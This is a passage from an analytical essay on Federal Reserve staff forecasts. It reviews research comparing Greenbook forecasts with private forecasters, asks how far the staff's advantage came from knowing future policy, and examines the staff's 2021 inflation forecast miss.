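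It would also count against Warsh if members disagreed about the economy in ways their forecasts did not show. *How the Fed Makes Decisions* (Howes, Dordal I Carreras and colleagues, 2025) found such disagreement in several decades of FOMC transcripts, from an era when participants did not expect their words to be published. Members had the same staff forecast but often wanted different interest rates. Mostly they disagreed about how the economy worked. Some thought higher rates mainly reduced inflation, while others thought they mainly reduced output and jobs.

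This is also a problem for Svensson's division of labor, in which the committee decides how much inflation to tolerate and the staff estimate how many jobs would be lost by reducing it. Policymakers who seemed more tolerant of inflation often turned out to believe that reducing it would put more people out of work. It is impossible to tell from a vote alone whether it reflects that belief or a greater tolerance for inflation.

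Howes and colleagues did find pressure to conform, though it came from the chair. The final decision followed the chair's preference almost one for one. Members who voted against the majority had less influence on later decisions, which could discourage a member from acting on an independent view even if the staff forecast were easy to challenge. Jeffrey Lacker (2024), a former president of the Richmond Fed, suggested two further reasons why views had become less diverse: the Board had become more involved in the search for Reserve Bank presidents, and norms about what participants say in public seemed to have shifted.

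Warsh's arithmetic is sound, but his evidence for groupthink is suggestive at best. More independence would help only if members' separate views contained information the staff lacked, and the Romers' test gives little reason to expect that they would.

### Who answers for the forecast

Ellison and Sargent quote a different answer to the Romers, given in 2008 by Vincent Reinhart, a former director of monetary affairs at the Federal Reserve. He said that members are not there primarily to forecast, and that the political system has to hold them accountable for the outcomes of their decisions. In his view, they "can be bad forecasters and good policymakers" if their different views of the outlook inform their choice.

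The public can hold committee members to account in ways that it cannot hold the staff. The chair has to answer questions in Congress years before the public can see the staff forecast. If the committee simply adopts that forecast and it turns out to be badly wrong, members can say that they followed the staff, and the staff can say that they did not set the interest rate. Members who answer for a decision should be able to give reasons for it, but a member who has never examined the forecast can only repeat what the staff said.

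Outsiders can fairly judge a decision that rested on someone else's forecast, contrary to the strongest form of this argument. In their 2026 retrospective, Romer and Romer compared the FOMC's decisions with forecasts from members, staff and private forecasters to assess whether the decisions were reasonable. The 2021 forecasts were wrong about how quickly inflation would disappear, but they still showed inflation above target for an extended period and unemployment well below the rate that keeps inflation steady. The Romers concluded that leaving the interest rate unchanged for so long did not appear reasonable, and members could not have blamed the forecasts for that decision, whoever made them.

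A decision that was sensible given a wrong forecast is harder to judge. Policymakers did not make the error, but they chose to rely on the staff who did. They can answer for that choice by showing that they asked how accurate the staff had been lately, which assumptions mattered most and what evidence would have changed the forecast. They need to understand the forecast well enough to ask these questions and recognize a poor answer, but they do not need to produce their own forecast.

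Separate forecasts can make it harder to hold a committee to account. Peter Fisher, who attended FOMC meetings for almost ten years, complained in the discussion of Warsh's paper that every participant had their own forecast, interest rate path and view of the committee's goals. Nobody could say which of these the committee as a whole supported. He preferred "individual input but collective accountability for the outcome", in which members argue from their own views and then answer together for what they decide.

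Accountability also limits how members can use a worst-case forecast. Such a forecast is not a prediction, so the public cannot judge members by its accuracy. Members who plan around one should instead state publicly, before the outcome is known, which danger they have in mind and how much lost output they would accept to guard against it.

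## Whether Federal Reserve staff knew more than private forecasters

The case for deferring to the staff requires their forecasts to compare well with forecasts other than the committee's. FOMC members are not professional forecasters, and if Ellison and Sargent are right, their forecasts were not meant as predictions. Private forecasters are a harder test. Clients pay them to be accurate, and they make their forecasts without seeing the staff's.

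Christina and David Romer compared staff forecasts with private ones twelve years before they tested the FOMC. *Federal Reserve Private Information and the Behavior of Interest Rates* (Romer and Romer, 1996) used staff forecasts from November 1965 to December 1991 and private forecasts from three sources: Data Resources, a forecasting company whose record went back to 1970; the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which started in late 1968; and the Blue Chip survey of about fifty banks, corporations and consulting firms, which started in 1980. The Romers used the median forecast from each survey and concentrated on inflation as measured by the GDP deflator, a price index for everything the economy produces.

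### What a private forecaster could have gained

The Romers wanted to know whether a private forecaster would have done better after seeing the Greenbook, not who was more accurate overall. They took the errors in the private forecasts and checked whether the gap between the staff and private forecasts could have predicted them:

*private forecast error = a + β × (staff forecast − private forecast)*

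The constant *a* was rarely distinguishable from zero. Without it, the equation gives the best prediction for someone who has both forecasts:

*best prediction = β × staff forecast + (1 − β) × private forecast*

Suppose a private forecaster expects 5 percent inflation and the staff expect 4 percent. If β is zero, the staff forecast doesn't help and the best prediction is still 5 percent. If β is one half, the best prediction is 4.5 percent. If β is one, it is 4 percent, and the private forecaster should simply use the staff forecast. If β is 1.5, it is 3.5 percent, which means the staff were right to expect lower inflation than the private forecaster but should have expected it to be lower still.

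The Romers' estimates of β for inflation were:

| Quarters ahead | Blue Chip | Data Resources | Survey of Professional Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (current quarter) | 0.16 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 1.04 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 0.97 | 1.01 | 1.14 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 1.24 | 1.45 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.53 | 1.73 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 1.64 | – |
| 6 | 0.84 | 1.43 | – |
| 7 | – | 1.53 | – |

All of these estimates are clearly above zero except Blue Chip's for the current quarter. The Romers put the typical estimate for later quarters between 1 and 1.5, although the Blue Chip estimates are somewhat lower.

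This regression requires the two weights to add up to one. The published version, *Federal Reserve Information and the Behavior of Interest Rates* (Romer and Romer, 2000), estimated the two weights without this constraint. According to the summary in *Do Federal Reserve Policy Surprises Reveal Superior Information about the Economy?* (Faust, Swanson and Wright, 2004), the staff forecast still received a weight of essentially one and the private forecast essentially zero, for output as well as inflation.

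The estimates stayed around one when the Romers left out October 1979 to December 1984. That period could have produced the result on its own, because in the early 1980s, when the Federal Reserve under Volcker was forcing inflation down, the staff correctly predicted a sharp fall and private forecasters did not. The Romers also put the staff at a disadvantage by using the Greenbook from the month before each private forecast, and the estimates fell only a little.

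Buying more private forecasts would not have made up the difference beyond the current quarter either. The Romers repeated the test for a Data Resources client who also had the Blue Chip forecast and, when available, the Survey of Professional Forecasters. The staff forecast added essentially nothing to these for the current quarter, but the client should have given it a weight of about 0.7 one quarter ahead and close to one further ahead.

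The 1996 estimates for output growth varied much more than those for inflation. Some were well below one, so private forecasters should have given their own forecasts some weight, and others were well above one. The staff also had a large advantage in forecasting growth for the current quarter, where their advantage on inflation was smallest.

### Measuring the present and predicting the future

Christopher Sims suggested that much of the Federal Reserve staff's success might come from the effort they put into working out the current state of the economy, which gives forecasters a head start in predicting the next year. For *The Role of Models and Probabilities in the Monetary Policy Process* (Sims, 2002), he interviewed staff at four central banks and compared the Federal Reserve's judgmental forecasts with seventeen years of forecasts from its model. His results generally favored the staff,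 especially on inflation, but he noted that their lead over private forecasters depended on the years he examined.

Jon Faust and Jonathan Wright tested Sims's suggestion in *Comparing Greenbook and Reduced Form Forecasts using a Large Realtime Dataset* (Faust and Wright, 2009). The Board had archived the database behind its economic model each time the staff finished a Greenbook. Faust and Wright used 145 of these archives, covering March 1980 to December 2000, which held the figures as they stood on the day, before any later revision. They applied ten statistical methods that use no economic theory to these figures. The simplest method predicted a variable from its own recent past, and the most elaborate drew on dozens of other series.

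They then added the staff's estimates for the quarter just ended to the statistical methods, followed by those for the current quarter and then the staff's forecasts for one, two and three quarters ahead. If the staff were better only at measuring the present, the methods should have forecast as accurately as the staff once they included the staff's estimates for the current quarter.

For output growth, they did catch up. From then on, a formula using only the last four quarters of growth did about as well as the staff. The staff's advantage was in the current quarter, where they could imitate much of the procedure government statisticians use to calculate output and allow for temporary disruptions such as dock strikes and hurricanes.

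Even when the methods were given the staff's forecasts for the next three quarters, they generally predicted inflation in later quarters less accurately than the staff did. This surprised Faust and Wright, who had expected the methods to compete well on both variables from a quarter or two ahead.

Their comparison was with formulas rather than private forecasters, but it narrows down what the staff were good at. Committee members who deferred to the staff on inflation got forecasts that were hard to find elsewhere, but for growth a year ahead they could have done about as well with simple arithmetic, given the staff's estimate of the current quarter.

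### Better analysis or better access

Whether committee members should have deferred to the staff depends on why the staff's forecasts were more accurate than private ones. Members had good reason to accept the forecasts if the staff understood inflation better than anyone else. But if the staff's advantage came from a better idea of what the committee would do next, it was of no use to members, who made those decisions themselves.

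The Romers thought the staff were better at processing and interpreting information that everyone had. They reached this view largely by elimination. The Federal Reserve receives official figures on unemployment and inflation at most a few days before the public, and both Data Resources and the Survey of Professional Forecasters usually finished their forecasts well after the staff. Early access should also help most with the current quarter, but the staff also had an advantage in forecasting inflation many quarters ahead. Early access may matter more for output, because the Federal Reserve itself compiles the index of industrial production. The remaining explanation was that the Federal Reserve put far more resources into forecasting than even the largest commercial forecaster. In *Monetary Policy* (Romer, 2002), a summary of her research, Christina Romer still considered this the most likely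 source of the advantage.

Faust and colleagues objected that the private sector as a whole spends far more on forecasting than any one firm. Enormous sums depend on future interest rates, so investors have a strong incentive to combine what separate forecasters know. The Romers' test with several private forecasts only partly answers this objection. The staff still did better, but combining forecasts does not fully combine the information behind them. If each of fifty forecasters knows something important that the others do not, the median forecast may reflect very little of it.

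Superior skill would explain the staff's record on inflation well. But nobody in this debate has shown that the forecasts improved when the Federal Reserve spent more on them, so the case for skill depends on how thoroughly the Romers ruled out other explanations.

Through bank supervision, the Federal Reserve learns things about banks' condition that the public does not. Joe Peek, Eric Rosengren and Geoffrey Tootell found in 1999 that supervision gave it significantly better information about the health of the banking sector, and that it had used this information in setting monetary policy. Faust and colleagues describe the finding but had no data to confirm or refute it.

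Supervisory data probably do not explain the advantage that the Romers measured. Weak banks lend less, which ought to slow output over the following year or so, but Faust and Wright found that the staff had no particular advantage in forecasting growth beyond the current quarter. The staff did best on inflation, where the condition of banks is less obviously useful. Serious banking trouble is also rare, so confidential supervisory reports could be very useful in a crisis and still hardly affect average forecast accuracy over twenty years. If the reports do improve decisions, that is a reason to show them directly to the committee, but it has little bearing on whether members should accept the staff's inflation forecast.

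### Knowing what the committee would do

The remaining explanation is that the policy path the staff assumed in their forecasts was usually closer to what the committee later did than private forecasters' guesses were.

The Romers gave two reasons for doubting that the staff's advantage came from knowing the committee's plans. First, monetary policy seems to have little effect on inflation for at least three or four quarters, but the staff's inflation forecasts were already better than private ones at one or two quarters ahead. The second reason was what the committee did after the staff forecast more inflation than private forecasters did. If the staff did so because they knew the committee was about to cut interest rates, a cut should follow. If they had instead noticed inflationary pressure that outsiders had missed, the committee should raise rates to counter it.

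The Romers found that interest rate increases were more common after the staff had forecast higher inflation than private forecasters. When the committee raised its target for the federal funds rate by one percentage point, the staff's inflation forecast for the coming year had been about a quarter of a point above private forecasts on average, though many of the individual estimates were only marginally statistically significant. The pattern makes it unlikely that inside knowledge of policy was the main reason the staff disagreed with outsiders, but that knowledge could still have made the staff's forecasts somewhat more accurate.

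Guisinger and colleagues tried to measure how much. They compared the staff with the Blue Chip survey from 1980 to 2016, using months in which both made a forecast. Up to 1993, the ordinary test gave much the same answer as the Romers had: from one to five quarters ahead, the staff's inflation forecasts encompassed Blue Chip's. (The advantage shrank later, as D'Agostino and Whelan (2007), in *Federal Reserve Information During the Great Moderation*, had already found for the years after 1991.)

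They then tried to remove the staff's knowledge of policy from the staff forecast. In principle, a forecast that assumes an interest rate path is the sum of a prediction from current data alone and an adjustment for any difference between the assumed path and the path the forecaster would have expected from those data. Any inside knowledge of future policy is in the adjustment, but the Greenbook contains only the sum.

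To get around this, Guisinger and colleagues used instrumental variables, a technique that replaces a suspect variable with the part of it that other, safer variables can predict. It took two steps:

1. They predicted the staff's inflation forecast from four Blue Chip forecasts made in the same month, for inflation, unemployment, output growth and the interest rate on three-month Treasury bills. Blue Chip forecasters did not know the Federal Reserve's plans, so the predicted values should not contain them either.
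2. They put these predicted values into the usual encompassing regression in place of the actual staff forecast. If the weights were still one on the staff and zero on Blue Chip, the staff's advantage did not depend on inside knowledge.

For the period before 1994, they rejected those weights at six of the eight horizons. They concluded that much of the staff's advantage disappeared once the staff and private forecasters had comparable information.

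This is less decisive than it sounds. They acknowledge that the procedure also removes everything else the staff knew and outsiders did not, so it cannot single out knowledge of policy. It may also remove skill. For example, if a staff specialist had worked out something about car prices that no combination of four Blue Chip numbers could reproduce, the first step would discard it.

The estimated weights also fit poorly with their conclusion. For forecasts made before 1994, one to four quarters ahead, the weight on the cleaned staff forecast was between 0.99 and 1.37, and the weight on Blue Chip was between −0.28 and −0.46. Tested separately, the staff weights were not clearly different from one, nor the Blue Chip weights from zero. The joint test rejected this combination of one and zero at two of the four horizons, but the estimates gave no sign that Blue Chip's forecast deserved a positive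 weight.

Guisinger and colleagues needed a test aimed specifically at interest rates, so they used Eurodollar futures, contracts whose prices show what short-term interest rates traders expect. For each forecast, they compared both the market's expected path and the Greenbook's assumed path with the rates that followed. They counted a path as right if it stayed within a certain margin of the actual rates in every quarter up to the horizon being tested.

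They then compared two groups of forecasts. In one, the staff had the path right and the market had it wrong. In the other, both were right or both were wrong, so neither had an obvious advantage. If the staff were ahead because they knew about policy, their forecasts should encompass Blue Chip's only in the group where the market was wrong and they were right. For forecasts two to four quarters ahead, made between 1982 and September 2008, the tests came out exactly this way:

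| Quarters ahead | Who had the path right | Weight on staff | Weight on Blue Chip | Number of forecasts | Did the staff encompass Blue Chip? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Staff only | 0.70 | 0.02 | 62 | Not rejected |
| 2 | Both or neither | 0.65 | 0.07 | 140 | Rejected |
| 3 | Staff only | 0.56 | −0.02 | 52 | Not rejected |
| 3 | Both or neither | 0.69 | 0.02 | 148 | Rejected |
| 4 | Staff only | 0.54 | 0.10 | 42 | Not rejected |
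| 4 | Both or neither | 0.61 | 0.09 | 160 | Rejected |

However, the weights are nearly the same in the two groups. Blue Chip's forecast deserved almost no weight in either. When only the staff had the path right, the weight on their forecast was slightly higher two quarters ahead but lower three and four quarters ahead. The groups differ most in the number of forecasts. The staff may have passed the test in the "staff only" rows mostly because those rows contain too few forecasts to make rejection likely. The comparison group is also a mixture, because when the market and the staff are both wrong about interest rates, they may be wrong in opposite directions.

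The mean squared errors support the same conclusion. Over the longer period to 2016, the staff's inflation forecasts were more accurate than Blue Chip's at every horizon, regardless of who had the path of policy right. When both had it right, the mean squared errors four quarters ahead were 0.62 for the staff and 1.20 for Blue Chip. That comparison uses only sixteen forecasts, but the gap should have closed if the staff's advantage came entirely from knowing more about policy.

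Guisinger and colleagues estimated how much of the gap in accuracy came from the staff's knowledge of policy. They related the size of each forecaster's inflation errors to the size of its errors about interest rates, unemployment and output. They then used this relationship to estimate how much more accurate private inflation forecasts would have been if private errors about interest rates had been as small as the staff's. Four quarters ahead, for example, the staff's mean squared error for inflation was 0.54 lower than Blue Chip's, and the staff's smaller errors about interest rates accounted for 0.22 of that 0.54.

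In a 2025 article, Guisinger and colleagues estimated the overall share at roughly 25 percent. In their 2023 working paper, they had reported an average of 20 to 30 percent, but the shares they listed were 24 percent for the current quarter, 72 percent one quarter ahead, and about 35 to 41 percent at longer horizons. One quarter ahead, the gap itself was too small to distinguish from zero. The 25 percent figure is therefore rough, and possibly low by their method.

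The estimate may also be too high. The committee raises interest rates when it expects inflation, so someone who sees inflation coming will also predict the rate increase. Part of what this calculation attributes to knowledge of policy may be knowledge of the economy.

The estimate does not overturn the Romers' explanation, because even on the higher figures more than half of the gap at the longer horizons remains. But comparisons with private forecasters somewhat overstate the staff's value as advisers, since part of the staff's lead came from anticipating the committee's own decisions.

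### Whether outsiders learn from the Fed's decisions

The Romers set out to explain why long-term interest rates usually rise when the Federal Reserve raises its short-term rate. This was puzzling because tighter policy should reduce inflation in the long run, and lower expected inflation should bring long-term rates down. They proposed that investors know the Federal Reserve is well informed, so when it raises rates, investors infer that it expects higher inflation and raise their own expectations.

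They found some support for this, though the evidence was uneven. After an increase of one percentage point in the federal funds target, private forecasters raised their inflation forecasts by 0.1 to 0.2 points. The estimates for Blue Chip were nearly all positive, but many of those for Data Resources were negative.

Faust and colleagues tested the idea using the delay before official statistics appear. The consumer price index for May comes out in the middle of June. A rate decision in early June cannot affect May's prices, so if a surprise in that decision helps predict the May figure, the Federal Reserve must have known something that forecasters did not. They examined nine major statistics and found little sign that surprises helped predict them. Forecasters did not systematically revise their forecasts after a surprise, and would not have gained by doing so. The one possible exception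 was industrial production, the series that the Federal Reserve compiles.

Michael Bauer and Eric Swanson argued instead, in *An Alternative Explanation for the "Fed Information Effect"* (2023), that forecasts move with policy because forecasters and the Federal Reserve respond to the same public news. Suppose a strong employment report comes out shortly before an FOMC meeting. The report leads forecasters to raise their forecasts and the committee to raise rates by more than markets had expected. A researcher who leaves out the report will see a surprise rate increase together with higher forecasts, and may wrongly conclude that forecasters learned from the Federal Reserve. Bauer and Swanson supported their account with their own survey of professional forecasters, the reactions of financial markets to FOMC announcements, and regressions that control for economic news.

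The Romers tried to account for public news by controlling for changes in the staff's own forecast between one private forecast and the next, and in another version for the latest employment report, though they admitted that they could not control for all of it. If Bauer and Swanson are right, outsiders learned little about the economy from rate changes. The staff could still have been the better forecasters, because the Romers' comparison of the forecasts does not depend on whether outsiders learned from the staff.

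## How the staff's advantage faded and why 2021 went wrong

The Romers' comparison of staff and private forecasts covered forecasts up to 1991. Economists who repeated it with later forecasts mostly found that the staff's lead had shrunk, although they disagree about when and by how much. In 2021, the staff badly underestimated inflation, as did almost all other professional forecasters.

### The 1990s

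D'Agostino and Whelan split the record where the Romers had stopped. For each period, they estimated the weights that would have best combined the staff forecast with the median of the Survey of Professional Forecasters:

| | Staff, 1974–1991 | Private, 1974–1991 | Staff, 1992–2001 | Private, 1992–2001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation, current quarter | 0.63 | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.20 |
| Inflation, four quarters ahead | 1.57 | −0.53 | 0.28 | 0.34 |
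| Growth, current quarter | 0.83 | 0.14 | 0.86 | −0.33 |
| Growth, four quarters ahead | 0.76 | 0.36 | −0.97 | 0.28 |

Until 1991, anyone predicting inflation a year ahead should have relied on the staff. After that, neither forecast had a weight clearly different from zero. For growth a year ahead, the staff's weight turned negative, and their mean squared error was 29 percent higher than that from always predicting the past average. D'Agostino and Whelan concluded that the staff remained more accurate only for inflation, and only over a very short horizon.

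Their own figures favor the staff somewhat more than the regression does. In the later period, the mean squared error for inflation four quarters ahead works out at about 0.71 for the staff and 1.10 for private forecasters. In the earlier period it was 2.47 and 4.04. The staff's error was more than a third lower both times. The regression probably differs because its constant corrects for bias. If private forecasters kept predicting too much inflation during the 1990s, the constant would remove that mistake, and the regression would not show the staff's advantage in having avoided it. A committee without hindsight would still have been better off with the staff's forecast.

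Inflation also varied much less after 1992. The two forecasts together explained 65 percent of the variation in inflation a year ahead before then, and 10 percent afterwards. When inflation barely moves, a good forecaster has few chances to do better than a mediocre one, and 40 quarters is a short period in which to detect the difference.

D'Agostino and Whelan doubted that the size of the Federal Reserve's staff fully explained its original lead, because the staff was still large after the lead had faded. They suggested that private forecasters had caught up. By the early 1990s the Fed had convinced people that it would keep inflation low, so insiders no longer knew much more than outsiders about how much inflation the FOMC would tolerate. In February 1994 the committee also began to announce its rate changes, and later it began to explain its view of the economy after meetings. This fits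 the estimate by Guisinger and colleagues that some of the staff's lead came from knowing future policy.

Private forecasters may have caught up without the staff's forecasts getting any worse. If so, a committee that deferred to the staff because nobody else forecast as well has lost much of its reason to defer.

### Recessions and large shocks

Recessions were also rare after 1991, which may explain part of the decline in the staff's record on growth. In *The Superiority of Greenbook Forecasts and the Role of Recessions*, Kishor (2010) found that before 1992 the staff's lead in forecasting real activity came from recessions. When he excluded them, the lead disappeared, and in some cases private forecasters did better. Recessions did not systematically affect the comparison for inflation.

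On this account, the staff may not have lost any skill at forecasting growth. The economy expanded from 1991 until 2001, and the staff had never had much of a lead in expansions. A lead in recessions matters more than its average size suggests, because a wrong interest rate destroys the most jobs then. But the result is based on only a handful of recessions.

*Does the federal reserve staff still beat private forecasters?*, a working paper by Jung, El-Shagi and Giesen (2014), found that the staff were ahead on both inflation and output over 1968 to 2006, and did relatively better when uncertainty was high. The published version, *Revisiting the relative forecast performances of Fed staff and private forecasters* (El-Shagi, Giesen and Jung, 2016), stressed that the ranking was unstable, shifting with the oil price shocks of the 1970s and with the Great Moderation, the long period of steadier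 growth and inflation that began in the mid-1980s.

An average over four decades can therefore overstate or understate the staff's advantage in a given year. The staff's lead over the whole period includes a large lead in the turbulent early years, so a committee in a calm year can't use that average to decide whether to prefer the staff. A poor record in calm years is also not enough to decide what to do when a shock arrives.

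*Does Central Bank Staff Beat Private Forecasters?* (El-Shagi, Giesen and Jung, 2012), an earlier draft, also covered the European Central Bank, which publishes its staff forecasts promptly. Its staff had a smaller advantage over private forecasters than the Federal Reserve's staff did, though the European record was only about ten years long. Private forecasters should find it easier to keep up when they can read the staff forecast.

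### Losing the lead in the short run

D'Agostino and Whelan had found that the staff still had an advantage in forecasting the next quarter or so. Hoesch, Rossi and Sekhposyan (2019), in *Has the Information Channel of Monetary Policy Disappeared?*, found that this faded too. They compared the staff with the Blue Chip survey from 1984 to 2015. They estimated the staff's weight over a moving window of 60 meetings, or about seven and a half years, instead of splitting the record at a chosen date.

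The staff's inflation and growth forecasts for the current and next quarter contained useful extra information until the early 2000s, but the evidence for this weakened afterward. Their forecasts for two to four quarters ahead added information only sporadically. But for unemployment and short-term interest rates, the staff kept an advantage for the current quarter throughout. When Hoesch and colleagues compared mean squared errors instead, the staff's lead on inflation faded earlier, during the 1990s.

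They also looked for sudden breaks and noticed that the dates roughly matched changes in how the FOMC communicates. The committee decided to publish its minutes in 1993, started giving guidance about future interest rates in August 2003 and launched the SEP in late 2007. Openness is a plausible cause, but the break dates are weak evidence for it. For inflation two to four quarters ahead, the best estimate for a single break is March 2003, with a 90 percent confidence interval from November 1995 to August 2008. The committee changed its communications so often in those years that an interval this wide was bound to include at least one change.

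### What a second forecast was worth

In May 2026, Dallas Fed economists Chudik and Martínez García compared the staff with Blue Chip over a longer period in *Fed's forecasting edge ebbed prepandemic, persisted in downside inflation surprises*. They used 318 staff forecasts of consumer price inflation over the next four quarters, from July 1980 to December 2019. The mean squared error was 1.63 for the staff, 1.58 for Blue Chip and 1.54 for a simple average of the two.

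The near tie combines two periods. The staff did better in the early years, but Blue Chip generally did better from the early 2000s on. At that time the staff worried more than private forecasters about inflation falling too far, and their lower inflation forecasts turned out to be wrong.

Guisinger and colleagues, using forecasts up to 2016, had still found the staff more accurate overall. But they scored each quarter separately, while Chudik and Martínez García scored inflation over a whole year. The Dallas measure also includes food and energy. Energy prices swing widely, and staff who specialize in other prices, such as hotel rates, have no special insight into oil.

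The three mean squared errors also make it possible to work out how far the staff and Blue Chip made the same mistakes. The error of the average forecast is half the sum of the two errors. Squaring it and averaging over all 318 forecasts gives:

*1.54 = (1.63 + 1.58 + 2 × average product of the two errors) / 4*

The average product must then be about 1.475. Dividing it by the square root of 1.63 × 1.58, about 1.605, gives a correlation of about 0.92. This correlation is uncentered, meaning it uses the errors themselves rather than their distance from the average error, so any bias the staff and Blue Chip share counts toward it. Rounding in the published figures could put it anywhere from about 0.91 to 0.93.

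If the errors had been uncorrelated, their average product would have been zero, and the average of the two forecasts would have had a mean squared error of (1.63 + 1.58) / 4, or about 0.80, half the staff's. Averaging actually reduced the staff's mean squared error by about 6 percent. The typical miss (the square root of the mean squared error) fell from 1.28 percentage points to 1.24.

Each forecaster's mean squared error can be split into a part common to both and a part of its own. The common part is about 1.48, which leaves about 0.16 for the staff and 0.11 for Blue Chip. Averaging the two forecasts can reduce only the individual parts, which were already small.

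A correlation of 0.92 doesn't prove groupthink. An unforeseeable shock, such as a war that doubles the price of oil, pushes every forecast off in the same direction, however independently the forecasters think. Shared data and shared economic theory have the same effect. The figures don't show how much each of these contributes, but whatever the cause, members who want protection against the staff's mistakes will get very little from another professional forecast of the same kind.

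Even so, reading Blue Chip takes very little effort, and it helped most when inflation came out far above the forecast. In the worst 5 percent of such misses, the staff's error exceeded 2.17 points, while Blue Chip's exceeded 1.60 and the average forecast's exceeded 1.87. The staff did slightly better on moderately large misses in the other direction, and there was little difference on the very largest. Blue Chip may have done better on the high side partly because its forecasts tended to be higher. A committee that particularly fears high inflation would still have found Blue Chip more useful than the 6 percent implies.

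### The forecasts for 2021

In May 2026, the public series of staff forecasts that Chudik and Martínez García used still ended in December 2019, so the 2021 Tealbooks were not yet available. The official delay is five years, but Chang and Levinson (2020), in *Raiders of the Lost High-Frequency Forecasts*, put the actual delay at about six, which would mean a release in 2027. Until then, outsiders have to rely on the staff retrospective that Peneva and colleagues prepared for the FOMC's 2025 strategy review.

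In March 2021, the latest figure for core inflation was 1.5 percent over twelve months. The staff expected a boom. Vaccination was going quickly and the government was spending heavily, so they projected growth of 6.5 percent for the year and unemployment below 3 percent by the end of 2022. They did expect this to push up prices, because firms would struggle to meet demand and because very low unemployment might raise inflation by more than usual. But they kept both effects modest, on several assumptions:

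- Shortages would be limited and temporary.
- Imports would meet an unusually large share of demand.
- People who had left the labor force would return by the end of 2022.
- The public would continue to expect low inflation in the long run.

The staff projected core inflation of 2.2 percent for 2021 and around 2 percent for the next two years.

By July, twelve-month core inflation had reached 3.5 percent. Vehicles and travel-related services accounted for more than 70 percent of the acceleration since March. The staff's explanation was that a semiconductor shortage was holding back car production and travel prices were recovering from their pandemic lows, and neither seemed likely to last. The staff raised their forecast for the year to 3.1 percent, which assumed that monthly price increases would slow in the second half.

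Core prices rose more slowly for a while, by about 0.25 percent a month from July to September, compared with 0.55 percent a month in the spring. The staff thought this supported their forecast, although they attributed part of the slowdown to the Delta variant of the virus. They had also seen that ports were congested and workers were not coming back as expected. In October they forecast 4.0 percent inflation for the year but thought the worst was over. They expected shortages to stop adding to inflation by the middle of 2022 and then to reduce it slightly as they cleared.

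Price increases picked up again in the last three months of 2021. In January 2022 the staff estimated that core inflation for 2021 had been 4.6 percent. They forecast 2.8 percent for 2022 and raised that to 3.8 percent in March. The first official figure for 2022 was 4.7 percent.

The committee's forecasts followed the same course. The table combines the staff's figures with the medians from the June edition of the Federal Reserve's *Summary of Economic Projections* (2021) and from the Federal Reserve's December edition, which also lists September's:

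| Date | Source | Core inflation for 2021, percent |
|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | Staff | 2.2 |
| June 2021 | Committee median | 3.0 |
| July 2021 | Staff | 3.1 |
| September 2021 | Committee median | 3.7 |
| October 2021 | Staff | 4.0 |
| December 2021 | Committee median | 4.4 |
| January 2022 | Staff estimate of the outcome | 4.6 |

From July onwards, each staff figure is a little higher than the committee's previous one, but the staff had about a month more data, so the table cannot show who forecast better.

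In September 2021, with most of the year gone, the participants' highest forecast for core inflation in 2021 was 4.2 percent. In December their forecasts for 2022 ranged from 2.4 to 3.2 percent, and even the highest was 1.5 percentage points too low. Yet 15 of the 18 participants said in December that the risks to core inflation were on the upside, meaning that they thought it was more likely to exceed their forecasts than to fall short of them.

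### Why the staff were wrong

A forecaster can misjudge either the things that drive inflation or how inflation responds to them. To separate these errors, Peneva and colleagues put the actual figures for unemployment, import prices and energy prices into a version of the staff's inflation equation estimated on pre-pandemic data. Even with these figures, the equation would have predicted only a small part of the rise in inflation.

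The staff had foreseen the rapid fall in unemployment, partly because they had predicted government spending well. They underestimated import and energy prices, but this mattered much less than the equation's failure. A wrong guess about interest rates could not explain much of the forecast error either, because its economic effects would mostly appear in the variables that Peneva and colleagues had corrected.

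The equation had no term for semiconductor shortages or port backlogs. It also measured slack by unemployment, which understated how hard it was to hire. Many economists have since preferred job vacancies per unemployed person. When Peneva and colleagues used that measure instead, the equation predicted only 0.15 percentage points more inflation in 2021 and 0.45 more in 2022. They say they still cannot tell how much each cause contributed.

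The staff had warned that inflation might be higher than they forecast. The March 2021 Tealbook contained an alternative scenario with much stronger price pressures, in which the public lost confidence that inflation would stay low. In that scenario, inflation including food and energy was 2.4 percent at the end of 2022, compared with an actual figure of about 6 percent.

The staff's bad case came from much the same understanding of inflation as their baseline, and actual inflation exceeded it by more than three percentage points. This seriously weakens the idea that members can take the staff's range of outcomes as given and simply choose a policy. Even a member with no rival forecast could have improved the discussion by asking what the committee should do if inflation reached 5 percent.

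The staff were still partly right about inflation. They continued to believe that most of the surge came from disruptions that would pass and that long-run inflation expectations would hold steady. In July 2022 they projected that inflation would fall by 4.9 points by the end of 2024, with unemployment rising by only 0.8 points. Inflation fell by about 4.5 points and unemployment rose by 0.5, so members who had lost all faith in the staff after 2021 would have disregarded a very good forecast.

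### Whether anyone else did better

Professional forecasters outside the Federal Reserve did no better in 2021, which is evidence against blaming the miss on conformity inside the Fed. In a comparison published by the Fed, the committee's median forecast for 2021 inflation, including food and energy, was within 0.2 percentage points of the Blue Chip consensus in March, June, September and December.

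The Chicago Fed's *Forecasting Inflation During the Pandemic* (2025) reports the same pattern over several years. It compares the committee's forecasts with those of the dealers that trade with the New York Fed and the Survey of Professional Forecasters. For core inflation a year ahead, the committee's average miss rose from 0.28 points before the pandemic to 1.39 points in forecasts made from spring 2020 to the end of 2023. The two professional groups missed by 1.46 and 1.54 points in the later period. The committee may have done slightly better because it made its forecasts a few weeks later. The comparison leaves out the staff because their forecasts were still secret.

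Households did better, at least by comparison. These are the average misses for consumer price inflation over the next year, in percentage points:

| | June 2013 to February 2019 | April 2020 to December 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Professional forecasters (Blue Chip Financial Forecasts) | 0.70 | 2.57 |
| Households (University of Michigan survey) | 1.22 | 2.18 |
| Households (New York Fed survey) | 1.83 | 2.55 |

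Households tend to expect more inflation than professionals do, so their forecasts might have been more accurate only because inflation happened to rise. The Chicago Fed checked this by subtracting each group's usual bias. The gap between the groups grew, with professionals missing by an average of 3.01 points and households by about 2.5.

Households may have predicted inflation well by assuming that its current rate would continue, which happened to be a good rule in 2021. That can't fully explain their success, because their expectations started rising in early 2020, before inflation did. They were thinking about prices differently from economists, and in those years this helped their predictions.

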